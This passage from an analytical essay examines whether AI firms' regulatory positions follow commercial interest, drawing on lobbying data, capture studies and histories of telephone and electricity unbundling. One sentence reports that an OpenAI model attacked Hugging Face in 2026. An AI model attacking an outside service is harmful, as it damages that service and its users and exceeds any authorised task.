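3. Score public statements and private lobbying separately.
4. Give extra weight to a position that would cost the firm money.
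5. Check whether a firm's position changes when it enters or leaves a layer, and whether it also changes when the firm's business stays the same.

Counting companies with no confirmed public position can change the score a good deal. Microsoft, Anthropic and Nvidia all took the public positions on the GAIN AI Act that were predicted. Amazon, whose support Reuters couldn't verify, and Meta, which stayed silent, also had reasons to back the act. Including them lowers the score from three out of three to three or four out of five, depending on whether Amazon's support is counted.

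The third step matters because firms may behave differently in private. Wei, Ezell and colleagues note in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The leaked text of Anthropic's bill was therefore useful evidence, although a leak shows only what somebody chose to leak.

The table scores five types of firm on export limits, customer checks by cloud providers, duties on model developers (including limits on open weights) and rules on particular uses of AI.

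| Firm type | Rules on chips | Rules on clouds | Rules on models | Rules on applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Match: Nvidia and AMD | No clear prediction | Match: Nvidia | No clear prediction |
| Large clouds | Match: Microsoft and, reportedly, Amazon | Mismatch: Microsoft | Match: Microsoft. Mismatch: Google | Match: Microsoft |
| Closed-model labs | Match: Anthropic. Mismatch: OpenAI | No clear prediction | Match: Anthropic. Mismatch: OpenAI | Match: OpenAI |
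| Open-weight developers | Mismatch: Meta | No clear prediction | Match: Meta. Mismatch: Mistral | Match: Mistral |
| Application firms | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Match: Palantir. Mismatch: American founders | Match: small European firms. Mismatch: car makers and retailers |

Firms matched the prediction in six of the fourteen cells that contain one, went against it in two and split in the other six. Anyone who fills in such a table in December 2026 already knows most of the positions, which violates the first step, so even this score is probably too high.

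Predictions based on commercial interest are most accurate for chip makers and for suppliers that want rules to fall on their customers' uses of AI. They are least accurate when a firm asks for a duty on itself, as Microsoft did with customer checks and OpenAI did with tests before release. Such requests should count as evidence of sincerity, but weaker evidence than they first seem, because Microsoft could afford the checks more easily than its smaller rivals, and OpenAI might pass the tests more easily than a newcomer.

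The entries for Google and OpenAI depend on the date. Google's absence from Nvidia's open-weight letter matched the prediction for a company that owns a closed lab, but Masnick (2026), a critic of Anthropic's stance, reports on the technology blog Techdirt that Google signed within days, as did OpenAI. Firms that buy models should want their suppliers to carry safety duties, yet KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) describes American founders and venture capitalists welcoming the White House's hands-off approach. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because some of those founders may build models themselves and investors often own parts of several layers.

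The fifth step gives the most awkward result. Microsoft's views on model rules changed as its claim on OpenAI's profits shrank, which fits the theory. But OpenAI changed its position twice while selling closed models throughout, so its place in the supply chain can't explain the changes. It advocated licences in 2023. In 2025 it told the White House that beating China largely required lighter regulation (Tech Brew, 2025). By September 2026 it was asking Congress for mandatory national rules, including evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

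### Rival explanations

Founders' beliefs may explain some positions better than profit does. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and started the company before it had a product to protect. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought some companies could sincerely want to put public safety first. Beliefs should outlast a change in commercial interest, so they are easiest to see when a position starts to hurt profits. Anthropic's draft bill weakens this explanation because it proposed light enforcement. The company's break with the rest of the industry over chip controls supports it, though tighter controls would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

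National security can be used to argue for looser or stricter rules. OpenAI used competition with China to argue for lighter rules at home, while Anthropic's chief executive opposes selling China powerful chips. Tech Brew found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all framed their 2025 proposals to the White House in national-security terms, and that OpenAI used the word "freedom" 22 times in 15 pages. In the same consultation, Google said the government should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on model development, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Defence contracts give labs another reason to sound patriotic, whatever they believe.

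Staff and public opinion also matter. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the July call for a way to pace development, and a lab that ignored them might lose researchers it can't easily replace. But public pressure doesn't always make a firm more willing to accept rules. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, argued in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that companies were spending so much on politics because Americans were demanding regulation.

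A firm may propose a mild rule because it fears a worse one. POGO, a government watchdog, cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. A lab that expects some law to pass has reason to propose its own version first. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies value certainty, and that large ones may want the law to codify what they already do. Anthropic's draft, which would have stopped states from passing their own frontier laws, fits these motives at least as well as a wish to burden rivals.

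### What lobbying totals can measure

American firms must disclose their federal lobbying spending every quarter. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in six months than in all of 2025. Over the same six months, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft $5 million, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, an article on the Norwegian technology site digi.no that cites the Financial Times.

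POGO reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Stan's three figures add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added payments that outside lobbying firms reported separately. By POGO's count, the three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it this year.

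Meta still spends far more on lobbying than OpenAI, Anthropic or Nvidia. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reports $5.9 million for the third quarter. Stan gives $5.99 million for the second, down 15% from the first, which must have been about $7 million. Meta's nine-month total of about $19 million is close to POGO's total for the other three combined, though Meta also lobbies about many things besides AI.

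Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in election money from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms. The money went to industry-affiliated super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums for election campaigns, and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

These totals don't show a firm's motive. Disclosure forms list the subjects a firm lobbied on, but don't require it to say which side it took. Axios lists AI safety standards among Anthropic's topics, but a company could lobby on that subject for stronger standards or weaker ones. Antitrust, which Gold's headline mentions, is just as ambiguous, because labs would need relief from competition law whether they wanted to slow down together for safety or form a cartel.

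The totals are more useful for checking other claims. Senator Banks said that Nvidia spent $5 million fighting the GAIN AI Act. At its second-quarter 2026 rate, Nvidia would take a full year to spend $5 million on all its disclosed lobbying, so his figure probably includes more than that one bill.

Share prices could measure a firm's interest, as they did for the cotton-dust standard, but many AI bills would move them too little to detect. In the earlier shortage example, giving American buyers priority cost the chip maker about 2% of its gross profit. If a vote made that law 30 percentage points more likely, the maker's shares should fall by about 0.6%, and Nvidia's shares often move more than that on an ordinary day. OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to list their shares in July 2026, so they have no share prices to study for earlier bills. Even a clear result would show only what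 investors expected a firm to earn, which doesn't explain why its executives took their position.

### Studies of consultations and capture

Consultation responses offer more detail, because firms have to give their reasons. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 American government consultations about AI and used language models to extract the sources they cited. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. This contrasts with earlier scholars' warnings that firms could use masses of technical information to gain control of regulators' decisions.

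Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations divide the work, which is another reason to score them separately. Tran and colleagues also found that 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Ten of the 38 were businesses and 13 were civil society groups, so self-citation isn't a reliable sign of a commercial motive.

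The study measures what commenters cited, not whether officials were persuaded. It also repeats the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's preferences doesn't by itself establish capture. For example, *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared public submissions to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan with the final version and found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns. But Tech Brew reported that the administration had committed to sparing businesses "unnecessarily burdensome" requirements before it read the submissions, so the plan might have looked much the same if no company had written in.

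Wei and colleagues' study is still a useful starting point for research on capture in AI. In early 2024, they held 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They defined capture as a policy that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest, so a rule that suits a firm and also serves the public doesn't qualify. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or deciding which problems officials discuss, as an important channel of influence, and in 13 they named direct advocacy.

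Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed firms using AI policy against competitors. One said that developers weren't yet seeking regulatory barriers because they hadn't commercialised their products. That reason no longer holds, since labs now have large revenues to protect. Another said that barriers to entry don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is still true of audits that cost a fraction of 1% of a developer's spending. Most experts didn't think American AI policy was already captured.

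Later work has been more critical of industry. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 27 patterns of capture and found 249 examples in 100 news articles published around the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Arguments that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. The method counts such an argument whether or not the executive making it believes it, so it measures how often the argument appears in the news, not the motive for making it.

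*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the companies that have it. Even sincere companies can mislead officials, because they know more about the problems they work on than about those they ignore.

### The conflict-of-interest argument

In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026, November) points out that large American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage, so safety laws may be a convenient way to control the market.

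Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) made a similar charge in September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that leading labs "must slow the pace" of improving their models. Elon Musk agreed, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. The newspaper pointed out that their companies were still buying computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and Chinese labs would benefit if Americans dismissed the warnings. Wei and colleagues had already observed that accusations of capture often serve the accuser's own interests.

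The timing argument fits 2026 better than earlier years. OpenAI asked for licences in 2023, before Chinese open-weight models were a serious threat. In 2025, when it was worried about Chinese competition, it asked for lighter regulation. Models also became more dangerous in 2026, and one of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face that summer, so a sincerely concerned lab also had reason to speak up then. The argument is stronger when applied to specific provisions, such as a ban on Chinese models regardless of their safety.

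A conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't prove the claim false. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares AI safety with company accounts. Investors rely on independent auditors instead of letting public companies judge their own accounts or dismissing the accounts as worthless. The commentary supports the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers for this reason.

Regulators need to check for commercial interest in Nvidia's reassurances about AI risk as well as in the AI labs' warnings. They can give both less weight and still rely on incident reports and outside tests.

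## What telephone unbundling showed

Regulators weighed a company's safety claims against its commercial interests long before AI. For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran the American long-distance network and most local lines, and it owned the factory that made its telephones. It told regulators that other companies' equipment could damage the network. Governments later tried unbundling, which means making an integrated firm open or separate a bottleneck part of its business so that rivals can use it. Enough time has passed to learn what the companies knew and what some of the remedies achieved.

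### Danger as a reason to exclude rivals

AT&T's tariff, the list of prices and conditions it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), forbade customers to attach anything to the telephone that the company had not supplied. AT&T could cut off anyone who did.

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. Its maker had sold more than 125,000 since 1921 and complained to the FCC in 1948 that AT&T was frightening off its customers. The FCC found that the cup did no physical damage but could make the speaker sound fainter and less clear. It dismissed the complaint in 1955 because of this "public detriment".

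An appeals court reversed the decision. Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States of America*, pointed out that only the two people on the call were affected, and that a customer could produce the same muffled sound by cupping a hand. Customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The judge also thought it unfair that AT&T could sell a device until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for permission. In this case, more than four years passed between the last hearing and the FCC's decision.

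AT&T then rewrote its tariff but kept the ban on devices that connected its lines to anything else. The Carterfone linked a telephone to a two-way radio, and its inventor had sold about 3,500 of them by 1966. *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968) gave the FCC's reasons for striking down the ban. AT&T had argued that it couldn't be responsible for the network without absolute control of everything attached to it. The FCC replied that the tariff barred harmless devices along with harmful ones, and that AT&T could protect the network by setting reasonable technical standards.

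From the start of 1969, AT&T let customers connect other companies' equipment, but only through a protective device that AT&T supplied, installed and charged for. The FCC let the new tariff take effect without approving it.

The device cost about $6.00 a month, while renting a home telephone from AT&T cost about $1.25, according to Oakes (1983), an appeals court opinion in *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*. A customer who got a rival's telephone for free would still have paid about $57 a year more than one who rented from AT&T. Litton, which sold office telephone systems, claimed that the device added 18% to 35% to its customers' costs for small systems and 8% to 20% for large ones. *Deregulating Telecommunications*, a 1978 Cato Institute article, also found that the charge often exceeded what customers saved by buying elsewhere.

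Litton left the market in 1974 and sued. The trial revealed that an internal AT&T task force had rejected such a device in early 1968 as "a redundant, artificial and economic barrier" and recommended technical standards instead. A 1972 report to management said the company had "not been able to produce evidence of harm to anyone". AT&T required its device at an Atlanta hotel that had bought its switchboard directly from the manufacturer, but not at another Atlanta hotel that rented the same brand from AT&T.

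The jury found that AT&T had opposed technical standards in bad faith and awarded Litton $92.3 million, tripled to about $277 million under American competition law. AT&T argued that the Constitution protected its right to lobby a regulator, but the appeals court held that this protection didn't cover Litton's claim and upheld the award.

AT&T's case did have some support, however. Its figures showed over 25% more trouble reports on ordinary lines with customers' own equipment than on lines with only AT&T equipment, though they didn't show the cause. A National Academy of Sciences report found that outside equipment could harm the network and that the device was an acceptable protection. AT&T also feared that testing its competitors' products itself would break competition law. An appeals court reads the evidence in the winner's favour, so the ruling shows that a jury could reasonably believe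 Litton, not that every allegation was true. In a similar suit by Northeastern Telephone, the same court had reversed most of the verdict in 1981 and ordered a new trial over the design of the device, according to the ruling on Leagle, a legal database.

### A public standard

The FCC replaced the device with a registration programme, known as Part 68 after its place in the federal rules. Its technical standards covered four ways a telephone could harm the network: dangerous voltages, excessive signal power, electrical imbalance that lets callers hear other conversations, and faulty dialling signals. A manufacturer registered each model once. Customers could then plug in any registered model directly, and could still connect an unregistered one through AT&T's device.

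The programme also covered AT&T's own equipment, so the company had less reason to ask for a test that was impossible to pass. The Atlanta hotels would have had to meet the same requirements. The Fourth Circuit upheld the programme in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) and described the telephone companies' objections as an attempt to keep "private lawmaking authority" over independent manufacturers.

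Many state regulators had sided with AT&T because they kept home telephone bills low by letting it charge more for business equipment, and competition in that equipment threatened the subsidy. History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE* describes how the regulators studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment and concluded in 1973 that the equipment had made service worse. Five weeks later the FCC reported that it had found no statistically meaningful difference in the data between customers' equipment and the telephone companies'.

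The dissenting judge in the Fourth Circuit case thought the FCC had ignored the cost to households. He cited the state regulators' estimate that competition would cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980, and AT&T's estimate that registering its own equipment would cost $94 million in the first year. The majority answered that customers had been free to connect outside equipment since 1969, so registration had not caused most of the lost subsidy. The majority was right about the legal question, but households could still lose money if business customers stopped subsidising them.

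Registration of terminal equipment survived its last court challenge in October 1977, nine years after the Carterfone decision. In *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001), the FCC handed the standards and approvals to private bodies. According to a recent FCC filing, equipment must still either have approval or connect through protective circuitry.

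The safety concern justified a standard, but not letting AT&T apply its own. A regulator can check an AI rule for the same problem by asking whether a firm has evidence of harm, whether its own products face the same test, and whether a competitor can pass without buying something from that firm.

### Local companies against long-distance companies

The next dispute was about the telephone lines. To settle a government antitrust suit, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on January 1, 1984, and kept long distance and manufacturing. Seven regional companies took over the local business, and the settlement barred them from selling long-distance service, making equipment and, until 1991, providing information services. A company that owned the only wire into a home and also sold long distance could profit by giving competing long-distance companies worse connections. The settlement removed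 that motive by separating the two businesses.

By the mid-1990s, long-distance companies and new entrants wanted cheap access to local lines, and the regional companies wanted to sell long distance. Each side also wanted to limit the other's entry into its own business. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a regional company could sell long distance in its home states in exchange for opening its local network to competitors, which it had to show by meeting a 14-point checklist.

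The Act let the FCC decide which parts of the network local companies had to lease. By 1999 the list included the lines into homes, the switches that connect calls, the cables between exchanges, and the computer systems for ordering and repairs, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002). The ordering systems mattered because a local company could use them to sabotage competitors without raising the price it charged them. In early 2000 Bell Atlantic, the first regional company allowed to sell long distance in its own territory, paid $3 million to settle an FCC investigation into its mishandling of competitors' orders in New York.

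### What a leased line should cost

The FCC based the price of each part on what it would cost in a network that used the most efficient technology available and kept only the existing exchange locations. The local companies wanted the price to reflect what they had actually spent.

Suppose a line costs a local company $20 a month based on past spending, but would cost $14 in an efficient new network. The retail price is $28, and selling and billing cost $6 whichever company does them. The table shows what each company earns per month when the customer moves to an entrant.

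| Price of the leased line | Entrant earns | Local company earns |
|---|---|---|
| Customer stays with the local company | 0 | $2 |
| Past cost, $20 | $2 | 0 |
| Efficient cost, $14 | $8 | −$6 |

The choice of method shifts $6 a month for every leased line. The local companies called the FCC's method unreasonable because it assumed an imaginary network more efficient than any real one. The Justice Department's brief for the government, *Verizon Communications Inc. v. FCC*, defended the method as a reasonable choice, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002).

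A low lease price can also discourage new investment. Suppose a local company could spend 100 on faster lines that would earn 180 if demand were strong and 40 if it were weak, with equal chances. The expected income is 110, so it builds. If competitors can lease the lines for 100, they will do so only when demand is strong. The company then earns either 100 or 40, an average of 70, and doesn't build. It would build only if the lease price were at least 160. A regulator who sets the price at cost after demand proves strong therefore removes the profit that would have made up for the risk of a loss.

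### The retreat

The Act told the FCC to consider whether an entrant's service would be "impaired" without a part of the network, but it didn't define the word. Courts rejected the FCC's first two definitions, then struck down the way it applied the third.

| FCC's test | When an entrant was impaired | What the court objected to |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Its costs rose or its quality fell | Supreme Court, 1999: counted any difference, however small, and ignored other suppliers |
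| 1999 | The lack "materially" reduced what it could offer | D.C. Circuit, 2002: confused the ordinary costs of starting a business with the costs of facing a natural monopoly, and ignored differences between markets |
| 2003 | Entry was likely to be uneconomic | D.C. Circuit, 2004: not the definition but its use, which let state regulators make decisions that Congress had given to the FCC and imposed a national rule on switches despite local differences |

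The 2002 objection is the most useful for judging other industries. Every new firm has higher costs than an established one, because it has fewer customers. The court wanted the FCC to require leasing only where the cost difference came from a natural monopoly, meaning that building a second copy would be wasteful. That was probably true of the copper lines along every street. Requiring leases was harder to justify for switches, which an entrant could buy, and for cables between exchanges, since by 1999 at least three competitors were already supplying their own in 47 of the 50 largest areas.

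The court also thought entrants were competing in the wrong markets. State regulators held home and rural prices below cost and let local companies recover the money from businesses in cities. An entrant could lease cheaply, sell to the overcharged businesses and ignore everyone else. The court said the FCC had overlooked this advantage when it counted the entrants' disadvantages.

In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), the D.C. Circuit treated lobbying positions as evidence. It took the "ardent preferences" of local companies for a narrow leasing duty, and of entrants for a broad one, as a sign that lease prices were well below what the local companies had spent.

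The FCC had already stopped requiring local companies to share the part of the copper line that carried broadband in 2003, and had exempted most new fibre to homes. The 2004 ruling left those decisions in place. The FCC's next order, released in February 2005, ended the duty to lease switches for homes and small businesses. According to a summary in Light Reading, a telecoms news site, competitors got 12 months to stop using high-capacity lines that they could obtain elsewhere and 18 months to give up unused fibre, paying 115% of the old price in the meantime.

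Entrants had been serving roughly 17 million customer lines by leasing both the line and the switch, so the order ended much of their business. AT&T had announced in July 2004 that it would stop seeking new residential customers. In 2005 SBC, one of the regional companies, bought AT&T and took its name. The new AT&T owned local lines and argued for the narrow leasing duties that the old AT&T had opposed.

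That reversal is strong evidence that a firm's place in the supply chain drove its position. The 1996 bargain also weakened once the local companies had permission to sell long distance. The last regional company won that permission throughout its home states in December 2003, and after that none had a reward left to earn by helping competitors. A government that offers AI firms a similar bargain would need to include a benefit that lasts only while they comply.

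### Openreach and equal terms

Britain changed how the parts of its main telephone company, BT, dealt with each other without breaking the company up. BT owned almost all the local lines outside areas with cable television, and its competitors complained that BT's retail business got better service than they did. In 2005 the regulator, Ofcom, was ready to refer BT to the competition authorities, which could have broken it up. BT avoided the referral by promising to put its local network in a separate division, Openreach, which opened in January 2006.

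This arrangement is called functional separation, because BT still owned Openreach but had to run it apart from the rest of the company. Openreach had its own headquarters, brand and management, and its managers' bonuses couldn't depend on how BT's other businesses performed. A board with a majority of independent members monitored whether BT kept its promises.

The most important promise was "equivalence of inputs", which required Openreach to supply BT's retail arm and its competitors with the same products, at the same price, on the same timetable and through the same ordering systems. The equal-access rules that some people now propose for AI come from this promise. Unlike a simple ban on discrimination, equivalence of inputs means that a slow ordering system hurts BT too, because its own staff have to use it.

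The number of lines that competitors rented to run with their own equipment rose from about 200,000 at the start of 2006 to more than five million by the end of 2009. Separation doesn't explain all of this growth, because Ofcom had also pushed down the rental price shortly beforehand and demand for broadband was growing everywhere.

Equal terms didn't settle every complaint. In 2017 Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had misused its contract terms in 2013 and 2014 to reduce the compensation it owed other providers for installing business lines late. BT's competitors also said Openreach invested too little because BT's head office controlled its budget. Sky, TalkTalk and Vodafone wanted BT to sell Openreach, as one would expect from companies that used its network.

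Ofcom instead pressed for legal separation, and BT agreed in March 2017. Openreach became a company with its own board, most of whose members are independent, and about 30,000 staff moved to it. BT still owns the company and sets its overall budget. Ofcom judged that this could deliver most of the benefits of a sale sooner and at less cost, partly because a sale would have meant dividing BT's pension scheme. Britain took about twelve years and two rounds of reform to get from the first promises to a separate company.

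### Evidence on investment

The investment example showed how a leasing duty could stop a company from building. The main studies measured different things, so it is less clear whether leasing duties did this in practice.

Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller studied more than 70 fixed-line telephone companies in 20 European countries over ten years in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (2012). They used an index of how strictly each country required access, and they accounted for the possibility that investment also affects regulation. Stricter access rules reduced investment by individual companies and by the industry as a whole. They also found that regulators required more access where established companies had invested more, which gives companies that expect this another reason to invest less.

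In *Unbundling the Incumbent* (2015), Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven compared the areas served by about 5,600 local exchanges in Britain between 2005 and 2009, as competitors moved into some and not others. Entry increased the number of people with broadband only in the early years, but it continued to improve speed because entrants installed better equipment in the exchanges to distinguish themselves from BT. Competition from cable, which had its own network and no duty to share it, improved both take-up and speed.

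Both results can be true, because a country can spend less on networks overall while customers on the existing lines get faster service. The British study is better at separating the effect of entry from national trends, because it compares thousands of areas under one regulator. But it can't show whether BT would have built a better network without the rules. Ofcom found in 2016 that only about 2% of British homes and businesses could get fibre all the way to the building, which is consistent with Grajek and Röller's result.

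American studies divided in much the same way. In a 2004 comparison of states, Robert Crandall, Allan Ingraham and Hal Singer found that entrants built more of their own lines, relative to the number they leased, where leasing was more expensive. This counts against the hope that entrants would lease first and build later. Robert Willig and colleagues, in a 2002 study that AT&T submitted to the FCC, found that local telephone companies invested more in states where leasing was cheaper, perhaps because competition forced them to improve. AT&T was leasing those lines at the time, so the study deserves the same caution as a legal brief.

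In *Natural Experiments in U.S. Broadband Regulation* (2008), Thomas Hazlett and Anil Caliskan compared DSL, the broadband service that runs over telephone lines, with cable, whose owners had no duty to share their lines. At the end of 2002 cable had nearly twice as many American broadband subscribers as DSL. After the FCC stopped requiring telephone companies to share their lines, DSL grew faster relative to cable. The timing supports the view that the sharing requirement had discouraged the telephone companies, although they were also cutting their prices in those years.

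Together, the studies suggest that forced access works best on an existing network that it would make no sense to copy. It is riskier where the government also wants companies to build something new.

### How far AI resembles the telephone network

A cloud provider that owns part of an AI lab is in a position similar to AT&T's. It controls something its competitors need, sells a competing product, and knows more than the regulator about what could go wrong. Requiring outside labs to buy its monitoring software while letting its own lab run without it would be a close equivalent of the protective device. Under the Atlanta test, the question would be whether the same model faces different conditions depending on who sells it.

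The telephone comparison is weaker on market entry. AT&T's customers usually had one wire into the building, whereas a lab can choose among several clouds, even if moving takes more than a year. New model developers also keep appearing, according to the OECD's count. Neither clouds nor models look like natural monopolies by the D.C. Circuit's standard, because several companies are building them at once. Advanced chip manufacturing may be the closest equivalent to the local line, since TSMC's technology is in almost every accelerator. A duty to lease computing power to rivals would therefore have less justification than telephone unbundling had, and it would risk the loss of investment that Grajek and Röller found.

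AI also has no single network for a faulty product to damage. Part 68 listed four electrical harms that a laboratory could measure before a telephone went on sale. Nobody has an equally complete list for AI models, whose dangers depend partly on who uses them and for what. A regulator that replaced a cloud provider's judgement with a public test would have to revise the test often, and a process that took nine years, as registration did, would be far too slow.

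The consequences of a mistake also differ. If the FCC had been wrong about the Carterfone, some callers would have heard crosstalk until AT&T disconnected the device. A developer can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded its weights. So in some AI cases it is reasonable to ask for evidence of safety before release, even though the FCC was right to ask AT&T for evidence of harm. But a firm that profits when a competitor fails shouldn't judge that evidence.

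## What electricity unbundling showed

Electricity is a closer comparison with AI on safety than the telephone is, because one firm's mistake can cut off power to millions of people who have never dealt with that firm. From the 1990s, American and European governments separated the parts of the power industry so that new firms could compete in some of them. They then had to find a way to stop the owners of the wires from favouring their own power stations, and to decide who would keep the system running once no single company controlled it.

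### Why only the wires are a monopoly

Power stations generate electricity, transmission lines carry it long distances at high voltage, and local distribution lines take it to buildings. Retail suppliers buy power in bulk and sell it to households and businesses. For most of the twentieth century, one company usually did all of this in its area.

Like local telephone lines, the wires are a natural monopoly because a second set would be wasteful. A retail supplier needs little beyond contracts and a billing system, so many can compete. Generation used to look like a monopoly too, because bigger plants made cheaper power. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities* (1996), the order that opened the wires, explains how that changed. From the 1970s, engineers found that units above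 600 megawatts could be out of service up to five times as much as units of around 100 megawatts. By the mid-1990s, a modest gas plant could produce power for 3 to 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, while recently built coal plants cost 4 to 7 cents and nuclear plants 9 to 15.

Independent firms could build those gas plants, but they needed the utilities' lines to reach customers. The switching calculation shows why utilities resisted carrying their power. If a utility earns 1 cent on carrying a unit of power and 1 cent on generating it, it profits from refusing to carry a rival's power when more than half of the rival's lost sales go to the utility instead. Customers in a town with one transmission line had nowhere else to buy, so all of those sales went to the utility.

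### Order 888

FERC's Order 888 required "functional unbundling", which has three parts. A utility had to buy transmission for its own new wholesale deals under the same published terms as everyone else. It had to quote separate prices for generation and transmission. It had to get its information about the state of the lines from the same electronic system its customers used. An accompanying code of conduct separated the staff who ran the lines from the staff who sold the power. BT later promised its competitors something similar with Openreach.

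More than 400 parties sent FERC over 20,000 pages of comments. By then, 106 of roughly 166 utilities had filed some kind of open-access terms, so much of the argument was about how fully utilities should separate their two businesses. Utilities such as Southern and Florida Power supported functional unbundling, as did their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute. Several said FERC had no authority to make them sell anything.

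Independent generators wanted more, and their association asked FERC to make utilities sell their power stations or at least move them into a separate company. The generator Calpine also wanted corporate separation, as did the American Forest & Paper Association, whose members' mills use a lot of electricity, and a coalition campaigning for competitive electricity markets. In FERC's next rulemaking, that coalition filed jointly with a national group of large industrial users, according to FERC's list of commenters. Enron, which made its money trading energy, lobbied for open access to power lines throughout the 1990s. It continued after buying an Oregon utility in 1997, presumably because trading across the whole country was worth more to it than one local grid.

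These positions mostly match what each firm stood to gain. The exceptions were the Defense Department and a group of industrial users in Texas, buyers that supported the milder version. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which sold no power, proposed a middle course in which utilities would keep their lines but an independent operator would run them. They thought this would be easier to enforce than functional unbundling and cheaper than forced sales.

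FERC chose functional unbundling, the milder version, because it had no evidence that this approach would fail. It also let utilities recover the cost of some plants they had built for customers who then left, which gave the utilities less reason to oppose the change. Three years later, FERC concluded that functional unbundling had not ended discrimination, and in Order 2000 it encouraged utilities to hand control of their lines to regional operators. Utilities in the Southeast, Northwest and Southwest mostly declined.

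It is hard to say how badly Order 888 failed because, as Moot (2005) points out in *Whither Order No. 888?*, FERC relied on anecdotes and never measured how often utilities discriminated. Many new generators had entered the market, including in regions without an independent operator. Moot, a lawyer who became FERC's general counsel, thought the larger problem was the vague rules for measuring and allocating scarce line capacity. When a line was full, a utility and a rival often disagreed about what the rule required, so nobody could tell whether the utility had broken it, and tougher penalties would not have helped.

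He recommended clearer rules, and more disclosure wherever the rules had to stay loose. The same approach applies readily to AI. If a law lets a cloud provider decide which customers are too dangerous to serve, the provider should at least have to record each refusal, the reason for it, and any case in which its own lab would have been refused under the same test.

### Europe's three options

In Europe, the argument was over whether power companies should own transmission grids. The European Commission wanted them to sell, a remedy known as ownership unbundling. France and Germany led a group of eight countries that wanted an alternative. Financial Times' *EU deal could have domino effect on sector* (2008) describes the two governments campaigning against a law that could have split EdF of France and E.ON and RWE of Germany. Nicola's *Eon turnaround upsets Germany's 'third way'* (2008) explains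 the German proposal, under which utilities would keep their grids and an independent operator would run them.

E.ON, one of the loudest opponents of separation, was also under investigation. According to European Sources Online, the Commission suspected it of holding back generating capacity to raise prices. It also suspected E.ON of favouring its own power stations when it bought the reserve power that keeps a grid in balance, and of passing the extra cost to consumers. On February 28, 2008, the day EU ministers met to discuss the energy market, E.ON offered to sell its grid and 4,800 megawatts of power stations if the Commission closed the cases. DW's *Shock Decision* (2008) notes that the German government had been lobbying in Brussels to spare the company this sale.

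E.ON had not changed its mind about the policy. Experts told Nicola that the deal would save it a large fine and at least €2 billion of work on the grid, and might protect its more valuable gas business from similar treatment. One of them, the economist Gert Brunekreeft, expected most of the gain in competition to come from selling the power stations and little from selling the grid. The Commission made the offer binding in November 2008 without ruling on whether E.ON had broken the law. NS Energy's *EU clears E.ON sale of German power lines to TenneT* (2010) reports that the buyer, the Dutch grid company TenneT, had no power stations to favour.

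The EU's 2009 energy package gave governments three options for grids that still belonged to integrated companies:

- Ownership unbundling, in which nobody may control both a grid and a power producer or supplier.
- An independent system operator, in which the integrated company owns the lines and an unrelated firm runs them.
- An independent transmission operator, in which the parent keeps the grid in a subsidiary with its own staff, assets and compliance officer, under close supervision by the regulator.

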